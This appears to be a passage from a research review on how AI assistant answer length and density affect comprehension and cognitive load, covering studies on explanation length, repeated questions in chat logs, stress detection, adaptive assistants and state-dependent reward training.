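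People also had fewer follow-up questions after reading an explanation, even when it had misled them, so a drop in questions does not prove that they understood.

The experiment compared answers with and without explanations, so the longer answers contained reasons as well as more words. Many people seem to have skimmed them. The paragraph about Brazil has about 80 words, which should take 20 seconds to read, but explanations added only about two seconds on average when Theta was right and ten when it was wrong. These differences were not statistically reliable.

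Extra text sometimes helped people catch a mistake. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with no explanation, so shortening the Brazil answer by cutting the figures would have removed the clue. Adding three source links to Theta's wrong one-sentence answers also raised people's accuracy from 22 to 32 percent, although they clicked on a link only 28 percent of the time.

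In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the added length did not improve accuracy.

### Spotting wrong reasoning

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, presented in March 2026, Friedman, Wang and colleagues found that medium-length explanations worked best in a small experiment on error detection. They had expected this, partly because of an earlier study of AI help with note-taking. People in that study preferred the most help but did better on a test after a moderate amount, which is another reason not to rely on user satisfaction.

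Twenty-four professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare each read 15 reasoning problems with GPT-5's analysis and verdict, and judged whether the AI was correct. In seven of the 15, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so the final line contradicted the steps before it. The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct judgment, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

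| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 24.5% (13–42) | 54.2% (36–71) | 30.7% (17–49) |
| AI right | 71.5% (53–85) | 81.1% (72–88) | 79.5% (54–93) |

Even with medium-length explanations, people caught a wrong verdict only about half the time, no better than guessing. With short and long ones, they mostly accepted it. Perhaps a short explanation gives too little reasoning to contradict the verdict, while a long one makes the reasoning harder to follow. Some participants noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end".

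This is weak evidence for an ideal length. With seven wrong verdicts divided among three length groups, one unusually easy problem could have produced the peak in the middle. The statistical model allowed for differences between problems but not between people. Length also varied only because GPT-5 happened to write more for some problems than others, so the content differed too. The longest explanation was half as long as the 300-word laptop reply, so the experiment can't show what happens at the lengths assistants often produce.

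Friedman and colleagues did not measure reading time or effort. They recommend a further study with explanations of 50, 100 and 150 words that all contain the same information.

### Repeated questions in real conversations

People in experiments like these have agreed to read. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang and colleagues instead looked for signs of difficulty in about 84,000 conversations that Americans had with ChatGPT or Gemini between July and October 2025. The users had chosen to share their histories for payment. About half the conversations were about finance and half were about health.

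The researchers looked for users who repeated an earlier request and users who said that they had not understood the AI's answer. To find repeats, a program removed common words from each prompt and compared the rest with every earlier prompt in the conversation:

similarity = max(S, J, 0.85 × C)

S measures how alike the two prompts are as strings of characters. J is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. C is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter prompt. Two prompts count as a repeat if their similarity is 0.72 or more.

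Suppose a user asks, "How do I restart a frozen laptop?" and later, "How do I restart a frozen laptop with a dead battery?" The prompts share three of their five distinct words (restart, frozen, laptop), so J is 0.6. But C is 1, because the later prompt contains every word of the earlier one. The similarity is therefore at least 0.85, and the program counts a repeat, even though the user may have understood the first answer and just added a detail.

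Requests for clarification are a more specific sign. To find them, the researchers trained a classifier to separate complaints about the answer ("I don't get your answer") from questions about the subject ("what does this term mean"). The classifier did very well on test messages, but it may do somewhat worse on real users' messages because the data included AI-written examples.

#### The regression

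Wang and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict whether a conversation would contain a repeat and, separately, whether it would contain a request for clarification. The predictors included the average length of the AI's answers, their readability, the amount of formatting, the variety of their vocabulary and their information density, which is the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. The researchers measured these only up to the first sign of difficulty, so that later answers could not affect the prediction. They controlled for the topic, the user's aim, the assistant, and the length and readability of the user's prompts, and accounted for the similarity between conversations from the same person.

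Longer answers went with fewer repeats in both finance and health. Each additional word multiplied the odds of a repeat by about 0.997, so an extra 100 words went with odds roughly a quarter lower. In finance, length on its own had no reliable relation to requests for clarification. More formatting went with more repeats in both subjects, but with fewer requests for clarification in health. Looking up a single fact went with fewer repeats, while complex financial research went with about twice the odds of a repeat.

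#### Varied vocabulary in short and long answers

The clearest pattern that appeared in both subjects involved vocabulary. The researchers measured its variety by how long a text runs, on average, before it starts to reuse words heavily. To let the effect of variety depend on length, they included a product of the two:

log-odds of a repeat = a + b · length + c · variety + d · (length × variety) + other terms

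The effect of variety at a given length is then c + d · length. In short answers, more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeats, so c is negative. This advantage shrank as answers grew, so d is positive. In finance, the advantage disappeared at about 600 words, and above that length more varied vocabulary went with slightly more repeats. The advantage also shrank with length in health, but the researchers warn against treating 600 words as a general limit.

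Information density showed a similar pattern, though only in finance. Longer answers came with fewer requests for clarification when density was low and more when it was high. Wang and colleagues propose that readers have a "complexity budget": they can handle varied words or dense information in a short answer, but the demands add up in a long one. That is plausible, but they didn't measure readers' capacity. A short answer with little variety might also lead users to ask again because it is generic rather than hard to read.

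#### Why the logs can't show cause

Nobody assigned these users long or short answers. A complicated question can draw a long answer and also be hard to understand, which would make length look harmful even if the extra text helped. The results could also understate the harm of long answers. Someone who gets short answers may write more prompts to get the same information, which gives them more chances to repeat themselves, and the controls don't include the number of prompts. People overwhelmed by a long answer may also close the window, and the program would record no difficulty.

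The regression leaves large differences between the assistants unexplained. Even after all the adjustments, the odds of a repeat were about four times as high in Gemini conversations as in ChatGPT conversations. The researchers don't take this as proof that Gemini is harder to understand, because its users and their tasks may differ from ChatGPT's. Such differences could also explain any link between answer length and repeats.

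Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wu and others in which longer dialogue and more information raised cognitive load and made people more inclined to stop using the assistant.

### Confused students and a widening task

Longer answers were associated with more difficulty in a study of students who were already confused. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between undergraduates and an AI tutor in a programming-heavy course in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*. They identified 1,718 moments when a student repeated a question, rephrased it or made the same error again, and then checked the student's next message. The tutor's replies at these moments averaged 442 words.

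Each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with 10 percent higher odds that the student was still confused and 20 percent lower odds that the student showed a sign of understanding. After the shortest quarter of replies, 20.8 percent of students were still confused, compared with 30.1 percent after the longest quarter. The odds of a sign of understanding were about twice as high after replies with an analogy, comparison or example, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Only 90 replies had one, so the size of that benefit is uncertain.

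These results don't necessarily contradict the ones from finance and health. Most people in the larger study had shown no difficulty when they received the answers, and a fuller answer may have saved them a second question. Extra text may be less useful to students who have already failed to follow one explanation. But Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge that the tutor may have written more when the problem was harder. They also counted a move to a new topic as a sign of understanding, although some of those students may have given up.

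The topic of the extra text may matter more than its length. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 34 finance professionals to value a fictional tire company within ten hours, with help from GPT-4o. The AI's replies averaged 404 words. The researchers divided the job into 101 graded subtasks, such as choosing a discount rate, and experts scored the finished reports from 0 to 5.

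The researchers estimated extraneous load from the transcripts, based on how closely the AI's replies matched the subtasks the person was working on, rather than measuring it in the people themselves. A one-standard-deviation increase in this estimate was associated with a drop of about 0.47 points in quality, compared with 0.15 for the same increase in subtask difficulty. Less experienced professionals showed most of the loss from poorly matched replies, which fits the idea that experts can more easily sort useful material from the rest.

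Lepine and colleagues then compared specific patterns in the AI's replies. The best predictor of poor work was task switching, where the AI brought up subtasks that the person had not asked about. Another pattern, which they call information sprawl, is drifting toward concepts far from the request. Sprawl was associated with lower quality when they tested it alone, but not once they accounted for switching. They suggest that the amount of information does less harm than the way it redirects the work. Sprawl measures distance in meaning rather than word count, so this was not a direct test of length. The causation may also run the other way, since a person who is lost may write muddled prompts, receive scattered replies and hand in a weak report.

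In the laptop reply, the advice on driver updates, a disk check and backups widens the task in this way, giving someone who wanted to do one thing three more jobs to consider. A paragraph of the same length that only repeated the restart instruction would be tedious, but it wouldn't make the reader wonder what to do next.

### Shorter text can take longer per word

An assistant can shorten an answer by leaving something out or by packing the same facts into fewer words. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) studied a mild case of the second. They told GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 news articles while keeping all the facts, then estimated how long each version would take to read.

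| Average | Original article | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 511 words | 496 words |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 milliseconds | 233.4 milliseconds |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 seconds | 115.6 seconds |

The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which slow readers down. The words were also easier to predict from context, which speeds readers up, but not enough to cancel the delay. Reading time per word tended to rise more in articles that were cut more. As a result, the percentage reduction in reading time was only about half the percentage reduction in length.

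The reading times are estimates from a model trained on recordings of people's eye movements, and nobody read these articles for the study. The model's typical error was about 15 milliseconds per word, several times the difference in the table. Averaging over hundreds of articles removes much of the random error, but the model might consistently overestimate or underestimate reading times for AI writing, because it was trained on people reading newspaper articles, a novel and encyclopedia entries. The result also matters mainly for small cuts. If the laptop reply shrank from 300 words to 20, the reader would finish far sooner even if each word took twice as long. Dense writing is a greater risk when a length penalty makes an assistant compress an answer whose facts the reader needs.

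### The missing experiment

A planned study would separate the effects of an answer's length from those of difficult language. *HARP* (2026), which introduces a platform for experiments with live AI assistants, describes a design in which people ask about a product document and receive short, medium or long replies in technical or everyday language. They then answer recall and comprehension questions and report their cognitive load. The design does not vary the reader's state. Data collection had not begun when the paper appeared in July 2026.

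An experiment that varied both fatigue and answer length would need at least four randomly assigned groups, with rested and tired people each reading either a short or a long answer. Researchers could tire half the participants with an hour or more of demanding memory tasks while the others watch a quiet film, and ask everyone how tired they feel before and after. Stress may affect reading differently from fatigue, so it would need a separate experiment, perhaps with the timed puzzles and discouraging feedback that Varkentin and colleagues used.

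The long answer should contain the same facts as the short one, as in the padding tests on raters and reward models. The padding instruction in *ConCISE* (2025) would work, but it also calls for extra explanations, which could add new information, so people would have to check the padded answers. Another version could add true but unneeded advice, such as the driver updates, because assistants' long answers often contain more than repetition. Each long version should have two forms, one with the key instruction at the start and one with it in the middle.

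In the pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), people could search long texts for the answers when the texts stayed on the screen. Many people's written answers were too short to judge, and some people relied on what they already knew. Questions about how to restart an invented device would solve the last problem, since nobody could already know the answer. Real users also search text for answers, so the experiment should measure searching and comprehension separately.

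Participants could first restart a simulated version of the device with the answer still on the screen. The researchers would record how long this took and whether they did it correctly. They would then remove the answer and use multiple-choice questions to test what participants had understood, including what happens to unsaved work. A day later, the simulated device would freeze again, and participants would have to restart it without the answer. Participants would also rate their effort and satisfaction, to show whether they notice the problems that the other measures detect.

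The researchers would also have to decide how to compare the groups before collecting data. Suppose that 98 percent of rested people restart the device with the short answer and 94 percent with the long one, compared with 90 and 80 percent of tired people. The long answer lowers the success rate by ten percentage points for tired people and only four for rested people. But it divides the odds of success by about 3.1 for rested people and only 2.3 for tired people, so length would appear to harm rested people more if the researchers compared odds. The number of additional failures is the more useful comparison for someone who needs the device to work.

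## Detecting a user's state and adapting the answer

Even if an experiment showed that tired people need shorter answers, an assistant would need some sign that a user was tired before it could adapt. Users can provide that sign themselves, or software can guess from their messages, past conversations or physical measurements. The table orders these sources from least to most intrusive.

| Source | What it can detect | How it can go wrong | What it reveals about the person |
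|---|---|---|---|
| A request or setting | The kind of answer the user wants | The user may not think to ask, or may forget an old setting | Only what the user chooses to disclose |
| Wording of the prompt | Mentions of tiredness or hurry, typing errors, unusually short messages | A phone keyboard, a second language or habit can produce the same signs | A guess about mood or health that the user did not offer |
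| Repeated questions | An answer that did not help | A follow-up can look like a repeat, and people who give up ask nothing | What the user finds difficult |
| Stored history | Lasting preferences and departures from habit | Last month's preference may not suit tonight | Routines, work, health and relationships |
| Cameras and body sensors | Facial expression, heart rhythm, sweating, eye movements | Each signal has many possible causes | Bodily data, and sometimes other people in the room |

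### Asking for a shorter answer

The simplest method is for the user to add "one line only" to the question. This requires no guessing about the user's state and applies only to the present moment, but a tired person has to think of it before the long answer arrives. Settings avoid that problem, though few control length directly.

OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, but none for length. The closest option is a "personality" called Efficient, which OpenAI describes as giving a direct answer first and then concise reasoning or steps. In OpenAI's sample answers to whether ants farm fungi, the Efficient answer is 37 words long and the default answer is 78.

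The Efficient setting also changes the tone. In another sample, a person asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, and the reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." An anxious user might want fewer words without the bluntness. Choosing more warmth as well might help, but OpenAI doesn't say how combining the two settings affects length.

Other companies rely more on written requests. Anthropic's *Configure and use styles* still listed a Concise preset for its assistant Claude in May 2026, but *Styles are moving to skills*, also from Anthropic, says the preset will be removed. Users can instead write a general instruction, or save a custom style as a "skill" and activate it in a conversation with a typed command. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* says users can adjust a response's length by continuing the chat, but by then the long version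 has already appeared. Developers who build on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have a verbosity setting, which defaults to medium. OpenAI suggests starting with low for concise responses.

Most of these settings suit a lasting preference better than a temporary state. Someone who selects Efficient after a night shift changes the style of every chat, and may still get brief answers days later when they want a detailed explanation of mortgages. A command that applies to a single conversation suits temporary tiredness better.

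None of these pages reports how much shorter the answers become. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, describes an output style as an instruction and says "nothing enforces it". The research that Borisov and colleagues summarize found that GPT-4 was often wordy even when told to be concise, but the findings are too old to describe current models. A developer could get a newer result by running the YapBench prompts with a brevity setting on and off, and adding questions that need detail to see whether the setting removes too much.

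### Guessing from messages and history

A user who types "been up 20 hrs, laptop frozen, what do i do" has disclosed their state. If they type only "laptop frozen, what do i do", software has to guess, and even a fairly accurate detector would often be wrong when it flags someone as exhausted. Suppose that 10 of every 100 users are exhausted and that a detector correctly classifies 80 percent of both exhausted and rested users. It flags 8 of the exhausted users and 18 of the 90 rested ones, so more than two-thirds of the people it flags are not exhausted. These mistakes do little harm if the adapted answer keeps further detail one tap away, but they could matter a great deal if it leaves the detail out.

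Repeated questions are better evidence that something went wrong, but they appear only after an answer has failed. A shorter reply isn't always the right response, since confused students in the tutoring study showed understanding more often after an analogy or example.

OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions and memory as ways to adapt ChatGPT to a user across conversations. Stored preferences can conflict with what the user wants now. OpenAI warns that a saved memory may override the chosen personality, so an old note that someone likes thorough explanations could weaken the effect of the Efficient personality. OpenAI also says that changes to custom instructions affect only future conversations.

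A user's history could also make guesses about their state more accurate by showing what is unusual for them. A terse message at 3 a.m. is more informative from someone who normally writes long ones at noon. But the system would need a record of when that person is usually awake, and a company's ability to infer this doesn't settle whether it should do so without consent.

### Intended and reported stress in a web quiz

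Detecting stress with body sensors still requires researchers to decide what counts as stress. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026) had 29 people answer 48 multiple-choice questions on a website. Half the questions had a 15-second countdown meant to cause stress. After each question, participants rated their stress and the question's difficulty from 1 to 7. The researchers recorded mouse movements, eye activity, heartbeats and skin conductance, which rises with sweating.

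The countdown increased reported stress on average, but the signs of each were mostly different. With the countdown running, people blinked less and paused the mouse less often. When they reported stress, their pupils were wider and they reversed the mouse's vertical direction more often. Only a rise in average skin conductance was common to both. A detector trained on deadlines might therefore learn to recognize hurrying and miss people who felt stressed for other reasons.

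Liu and colleagues then trained models to sort each response into one of four states: relaxed or stressed, with an easy or a difficult question. The best model was right 52 percent of the time when it predicted people's own reports and 45 percent when it predicted the conditions the researchers had set. But the two versions tied at 0.35 out of 1 on a measure that gives each state equal weight. The reports were probably spread less evenly across the four states, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The researchers take the difference in accuracy as a reason to train on reports.

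The model's accuracy in predicting reports fell to 46 percent for people whose data it had not seen. The researchers had also removed neutral ratings, which would make prediction harder in real use. They advise waiting until signs of difficulty persist over several questions, then offering the user a choice, such as a hint, instead of changing anything automatically.

### Aura's changes during an answer

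*Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a system that tracks the user's face through a webcam and can change an answer while it is still appearing. One model estimates the probability of each of seven expressions, such as happiness, surprise and anger. Aura converts these probabilities into four states (engaged, confused, frustrated and bored) using weights based on labeled videos of people learning online.

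Because a frown can mean many things, Aura doesn't act on a single image. It keeps a probability for each state and updates it with the formula

new b(s′) ∝ P(expression | s′) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, last action) · old b(s)

The sum predicts how the user's state may have changed since the last action, and the other factor updates that prediction using the user's latest expression. If confusion and engagement seem equally likely before the update, and the new expression is three times as likely in a confused person as in an engaged one, the probability of confusion rises to 75 percent.

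Aura then chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

expected value of a = Σ_s b(s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run benefit of taking action a when the user is in state s. The scoring rewards engagement, penalizes the other three states, and subtracts a small amount for intervening. Schuchert and Holz had too little data from real users to estimate Q, so they used 24,929 imaginary sessions that GPT-4o generated.

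Aura can continue normally, use an analogy, give an example, write more supportively, summarize, or simplify the language. Small add-ons to Meta's Llama-3-8B model produce the last five styles, and Aura can switch between styles at the end of a sentence. A minimum length of 500 characters keeps answers from becoming too brief.

Twenty people, mostly students, used Aura, ordinary Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o for six tasks each. In each task they had to learn a distinction that people often confuse, such as the one between two kinds of statistical error, and then classify four new examples. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 before and after, and the researchers calculated

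learning gain = (after − before) / (7 − before)

A person who went from 3 to 5 would have a gain of 0.5.

| Result | Aura | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learning gain, from self-ratings | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correct classifications | 89.3% | 90.4% | 89.8% |
| Average time with the assistant | 73 seconds | 93 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Participants who ranked it first | 11 | 4 | 5 |

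People spent 21 percent less time with Aura than with GPT-4o and classified the examples about equally well. Their self-reported learning gain was reliably higher with Aura than with Llama-3, but the difference across all three systems was not significant (p = 0.167).

There is little evidence of discomfort. One participant called Aura's analogies "weird". Schuchert and Holz suggest that unrequested changes can feel strange because they bypass the user's choice, but no participant reported noticing an answer change partway through.

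#### Adaptation or brevity?

The experiment can't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of writing less, because it had no version that was always brief and Schuchert and Holz don't report how long the answers were. All three systems displayed text one character at a time, apparently at 20 characters a second. At that speed, an answer about 400 characters (roughly 70 words) shorter would account for the whole 20 seconds saved over GPT-4o. Participants also described Aura as "concise and effective", which fits this explanation.

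Schuchert and Holz argue that removing any part of Aura would turn it back into the ordinary model, but a researcher could remove the camera and keep the special styles. One comparison group could always get the summary style, and another could get the style changes that a different person's face had triggered on the same task. If Aura did better than both, reading the individual user's face would probably explain some of the improvement.

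The styles also need checking for lost quality. An automatic grader scored them on nine abilities, and the simplifying style scored lower than the unmodified model on every one. The largest drop was in safety, from 4.16 to 3.53 out of 5. A user who seems confused or overwhelmed could therefore get an answer that is easier to read but less safe.

### Changing the tone, and a plan to measure attention

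*AdaptAI* (Gadhvi, Petkar and colleagues, 2025) changed an assistant's tone in response to the user's heart rhythm. A chest strap or smartwatch measures the time between heartbeats, and the system calculates the percentage of successive intervals that differ by more than 50 milliseconds. Below 20 percent, the system treats the user as highly stressed and uses a motivating tone, and above 50 percent, it treats the user as having low stress and uses a neutral one. These thresholds are the same for everyone, although heart rhythm also varies with age and fitness. The motivating tone could add words, which a hurried person may not welcome.

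Fifteen professionals did typing, mathematics, data-entry and web-design tasks with and without AdaptAI. Their average stress rating was 2.72 out of 5 with it and 3.16 without it. The system also suggested breaks and stretches and could draft emails, so we don't know how much its tone contributed. AdaptAI chose its suggestions using a wearable camera that took a picture every five seconds, and it used a microphone to pick up small tasks it could take over. In testing, the software misidentified a hand dryer as a food dispenser. Gadhvi and colleagues acknowledge that such equipment may record other people without notifying them.

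In *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) proposes combining eye tracking with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. Zhang had not yet run the user study when the paper appeared, but expects to identify five states of attention with at least 70 percent accuracy, well above what Liu and colleagues achieved with four states of a different kind.

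Zhang's plan is more useful as a list of possible responses. For an overloaded user, the assistant would give short summaries and steps, hide nonessential parts of the screen and suggest a break. For a distracted user, it would show one message at a time and add pulsing icons and surprising facts to regain attention. If the distraction is a crying child, those additions would increase extraneous load. The assistant would also give highly attentive users long, technical answers, although someone concentrating hard may need only one line.

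### Controls that need no guess

Wani (2026), in *RecalibrateGPT*, leaves the decision to the user. The prototype adds five buttons to a conversation:

- Anchor brings a reply that has drifted back to the user's original goal.
- Replay condenses the conversation into established facts, open questions and a next step.
- Delta shows what changed between the last two replies.
- Scope lists subtopics and expands the one the user taps.
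- Steer offers three follow-up questions.

Wani based the design of RecalibrateGPT on complaints from 12 experienced users, one of whom described "rereading to find the one line that actually mattered". The same 12 people then compared it with an ordinary chat about diabetes, and rated the workload at 2.7 out of 7 for RecalibrateGPT and 5.4 for the ordinary chat. But they saw the two side by side in a simulated scenario, and RecalibrateGPT was designed around their own complaints. Wani treats the figures as a sign that the idea is feasible, not as an estimate of its effect.

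The buttons reveal nothing about the user except what they press, but choosing among five may be too much for someone who is exhausted. A single button for a shorter version would be easier to use and test.

### Changing the format as well as the length

Putting the answer first helps a tired reader without requiring the assistant to detect tiredness, and a rested reader can still read on. A developer could therefore make this the default for everyone.

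Giving one step at a time suits longer procedures, such as a forty-step operating system reinstall. The user has less to keep track of but must send more messages and can't see the later steps. Someone might start at midnight without knowing that step 12 erases the disk, so the assistant should mention long waits and irreversible steps at the start.

Offering detail on request keeps the first reply short, but it works only if the user can tell what else is available. A specific offer, such as "Ask me how to stop this happening again", is more helpful than a general offer of more information. The assistant can also recommend one option instead of listing five. This saves the user effort when any of the options would do, but it hides trade-offs when the choice depends on the user's circumstances, as with a mortgage.

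Suppose an exhausted caregiver asks at 1 a.m. whether their father can have more acetaminophen (also called paracetamol). He took two 500-milligram tablets at 10 p.m. and is still in pain. The caregiver has typed in the directions from his label: two tablets at a time, at least six hours apart, and no more than six in 24 hours. A full answer might read:

> Your father can have two more tablets at 4 a.m. at the earliest, because he had two at 10 p.m. and the label requires at least six hours between doses. He must not have more than six tablets in 24 hours, including any he took earlier in the day. He also must not take other medicines that contain acetaminophen, such as many cold and flu remedies. Too much can seriously damage his liver, even if he feels well at first, so you should call poison control or emergency services right away if he may have had too much. Until the next dose, a warm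 or cold pack, a change of position or quiet music may make him more comfortable. Writing down each dose can help prevent mistakes, and his doctor can review his treatment if the pain continues.

An adapted answer might read:

> He can't have two more tablets until 4 a.m. Before you give them, count the tablets he has had in the past 24 hours. The total, including these two, must not be more than six. Do not give him any other medicine that contains acetaminophen, such as many cold and flu remedies. Too much can seriously damage his liver, even if he feels well. If he may have had too much, call poison control or emergency services right away. Reply "pain" for ways to make him comfortable until 4 a.m.

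The adapted version has 92 words instead of 162, and the answer comes in the first two words instead of the third sentence. Most of what remains is the safety warning. A strict one-line limit would have removed that warning, and a model that treats every sentence after the direct answer as padding might have removed it too.

Giving one step at a time would also be dangerous here if the assistant left the 24-hour limit for a second message, because the caregiver might put the phone down after the first. Before using this format, a developer could have a pharmacist list the points that must appear in the first reply, then check every adapted answer against that list.

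## Deciding whether the training target should depend on the user's state

A developer can adapt answers after training, with a setting or an instruction, without changing the training target. Or the developer can build the adaptation into preference training, so that the reward for a reply depends on whether the reader is rested or exhausted. The choice depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how far an assistant should act on a guess about the user's state.

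### Adding the user's state to the reward

An ordinary reward model scores answer y to prompt x as r(x, y), while a state-dependent one also takes the user's state s as input and scores the answer as r(x, y, s). For a question about a frozen laptop, a 300-word reply and a 20-word reply might tie when s is "rested", but the 20-word reply might score two points higher when s is "tired".

If the user types "been up 20 hrs, laptop frozen", the prompt x already includes the user's state, and an ordinary reward model can learn to use it if the raters did. A separate state variable s matters only when the prompt doesn't mention the state. A reward model without s learns from choices that raters made while at work and paying attention, so it probably comes closer to r(x, y, rested) than to an average over users.

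The reward can depend on the state even if the developer wants the same thing for every user:

r(x, y, s) = U(what happens when a person in state s reads y)

Here U is the same for everyone. It might add points if the user restarts the laptop, add more if they know that unsaved work will be lost, and subtract a little for each second of reading. The best answer can still differ between tired and rested users, because the same text affects them differently.

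A developer could also use a different target U for each state, for example by deciding that tired people need to understand less, or that comfort should count for more. A tired borrower choosing a mortgage could then get an answer that omits the exit fee, and training would count it as a success. If the target were always the borrower's understanding, that answer would score badly whether or not the borrower was tired.

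A fixed target is easier to defend but harder to train on, because a rater can give a preference in two minutes, while measuring understanding takes a test. The developer still has to decide how much reading a piece of information is worth.

### What one length for everyone costs

An invented model shows how much adaptation could gain. Suppose that an answer of L words is worth

value = 10 · ln(1 + L/50) − cL

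The first term is the benefit of the information, which grows more slowly as the answer gets longer. The second is the effort of reading, at c points per word. Let c be 0.04 for rested readers and 0.10 for tired ones, in equal numbers. The value is highest where one more word adds as much benefit as effort:

10 / (50 + L) = c, so L = 10/c − 50

The best length is 200 words for rested readers and 50 for tired ones. If everyone must get the same length, the best is about 93 words, based on the average burden of 0.07 per word.

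| Length of answers | Value to rested readers | Value to tired readers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words for everyone | 8.1 | −3.9 | 2.1 |
| 93 words for everyone | 6.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 200 for rested readers, 50 for tired ones | 8.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

The top row shows the result when rested raters set one length for everybody. At that length, tired readers would be better off with no answer, which has a value of zero. Cutting every answer to 93 words gives tired readers 5.1 of the 5.8 points they could gain from perfect adaptation. Most of the remaining benefit of adapting goes to rested readers, who get their longer answers back.

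Perfect adaptation requires knowing everyone's state. If the system misjudges a share e of each group, some tired readers get 200 words and lose 5.8 points each, and some rested readers get 50 and lose 3.2. The average loss per mistake is 4.5 points:

mean value of switching = 5.013 − 4.5e

This beats the single length, worth 3.998 points, only if e is below about 23 percent.

A cautious system would allow for errors in classifying readers. If a share e of the readers it classifies as rested are actually tired, the expected penalty per word for that group is 0.04 + 0.06e. If the same share of those it classifies as tired are actually rested, the expected penalty is 0.10 − 0.06e. With these values in the formula for the best length, both lengths move toward 93 words as errors become more common.

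| Readers misjudged | Value of switching between 200 and 50 words | Cautious lengths | Value of cautious lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.01 | 200 and 50 | 5.01 |
| 10% | 4.56 | 167 and 56 | 4.62 |
| 20% | 4.11 | 142 and 64 | 4.34 |
| 30% | 3.66 | 122 and 72 | 4.15 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 93 and 93 | 4.00 |

The threshold also depends on what share of readers are tired. If only one in ten is tired, the best single length rises to 167 words, and switching helps only if the system misjudges fewer than 14 percent of readers. The previous section's hypothetical detector, which got 20 percent of each group wrong, would therefore serve readers worse than the single length.

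All of this assumes that each additional word takes tired readers more effort than it takes rested ones, which the research on stress and fatigue has not established. If tiredness made every answer harder to read by the same amount, whatever its length, c would be the same for both groups and the best length would be 200 words for everyone.

### Reasons to use the state

If the assumption holds, the main argument for a state-dependent target is that a compromise length suits nobody exactly. People also adjust this way for one another. A pharmacist who sees that a customer is exhausted might give the dose first and write the rest down, and most customers would call that good service.

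There are precedents in training and in published policy. ALBM already lets the value of length vary with the question, so a target that also varied with the reader would extend an existing idea. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) set out separate principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17, on the ground that their developmental needs differ from adults'. But age is a much easier basis for different treatment, because it changes slowly and people can often prove it, while fatigue may last only an evening.

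### Training on the preferences of particular people

To train a state-dependent reward model, a developer would need comparisons labeled with each rater's state. Research on personalized training shows what this might involve. Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025), in *WikiPersonas*, trained models on the preferences of individual people by changing the usual objective from

maximize the average of π(preferred answer | x)

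to

maximize the average of π(preferred answer | x, p)

where p describes the person. Replacing p with s would give the state-dependent version.

The researchers built 50 personas from famous people, such as the politician Bernie Sanders, who differ on 11 topics including diet and politics. GPT-4 wrote questions that each person might ask and picked the answer that person would probably prefer, producing 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs per persona. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choices 78 percent of the time. The researchers then compared separate add-ons for each persona with one shared model given a description of the person's preferences before the prompt. They found that the shared model could personalize its answers effectively, especially on topics where people disagree.

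Inferring those preferences from examples was difficult. GPT-4 read sample questions and preferred answers, then wrote descriptions of the personas. Its descriptions scored 0.29 for word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a reference description of the right persona and 0.26 with that of a random persona. Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning, but the small difference suggests that most of the text could have described almost anyone.

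Users' states might be easier to learn than their individual tastes, because a few states shared by millions of people would need less data than millions of separate tastes. Tang and colleagues give length as an example of a simple preference, which a developer can divide into short, medium and long. But a person's tiredness changes from day to day, while their politics probably won't, so the developer would have to record a rater's state at every comparison.

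LLM judges may be unable to supply the missing labels. Tang and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 matched outside annotators at predicting what someone would prefer, but was less reliable at predicting people's own choices. An LLM judge told to imagine an exhausted user may therefore have the same weakness as a rested rater told to do so.

### Objections to adapting by state

The risk of misjudging someone's state is serious but manageable, because a cautious system can make smaller adjustments when it is less certain. Privacy is harder to protect, because training on users' states creates a record of people when they are mentally overloaded, in addition to whatever the assistant detects during use. A developer could avoid collecting that record from users by recruiting volunteers and tiring them with demanding memory tasks. The finished assistant would still need information about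 each user's state, and the least intrusive way to get it is to let users report it themselves.

Adaptation can also be condescending. Few people want an assistant to tell them they seem too tired for the full explanation. Adapting silently avoids the insult, but a user wrongly judged to be tired has no reason to suspect the assistant left anything out. A neutral label such as "Short version", with the full answer one tap away, would disclose the change without commenting on the person.

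The most dangerous mistake is to leave out a warning. The caregiver's question about acetaminophen suggests a rule that a developer could add to any state-dependent reward:

choose y to maximize r(x, y, s), provided that y contains every point in K(x)

K(x) is the set of points that any safe answer to the prompt must include. It depends only on the question, not the user's state, so tiredness can change the order and wording of the warnings but can't remove them. For the caregiver, K(x) would be the pharmacist's list for the first reply. Experts can write such lists for common questions, but a model would have to write most of the others, and it could miss a required point.

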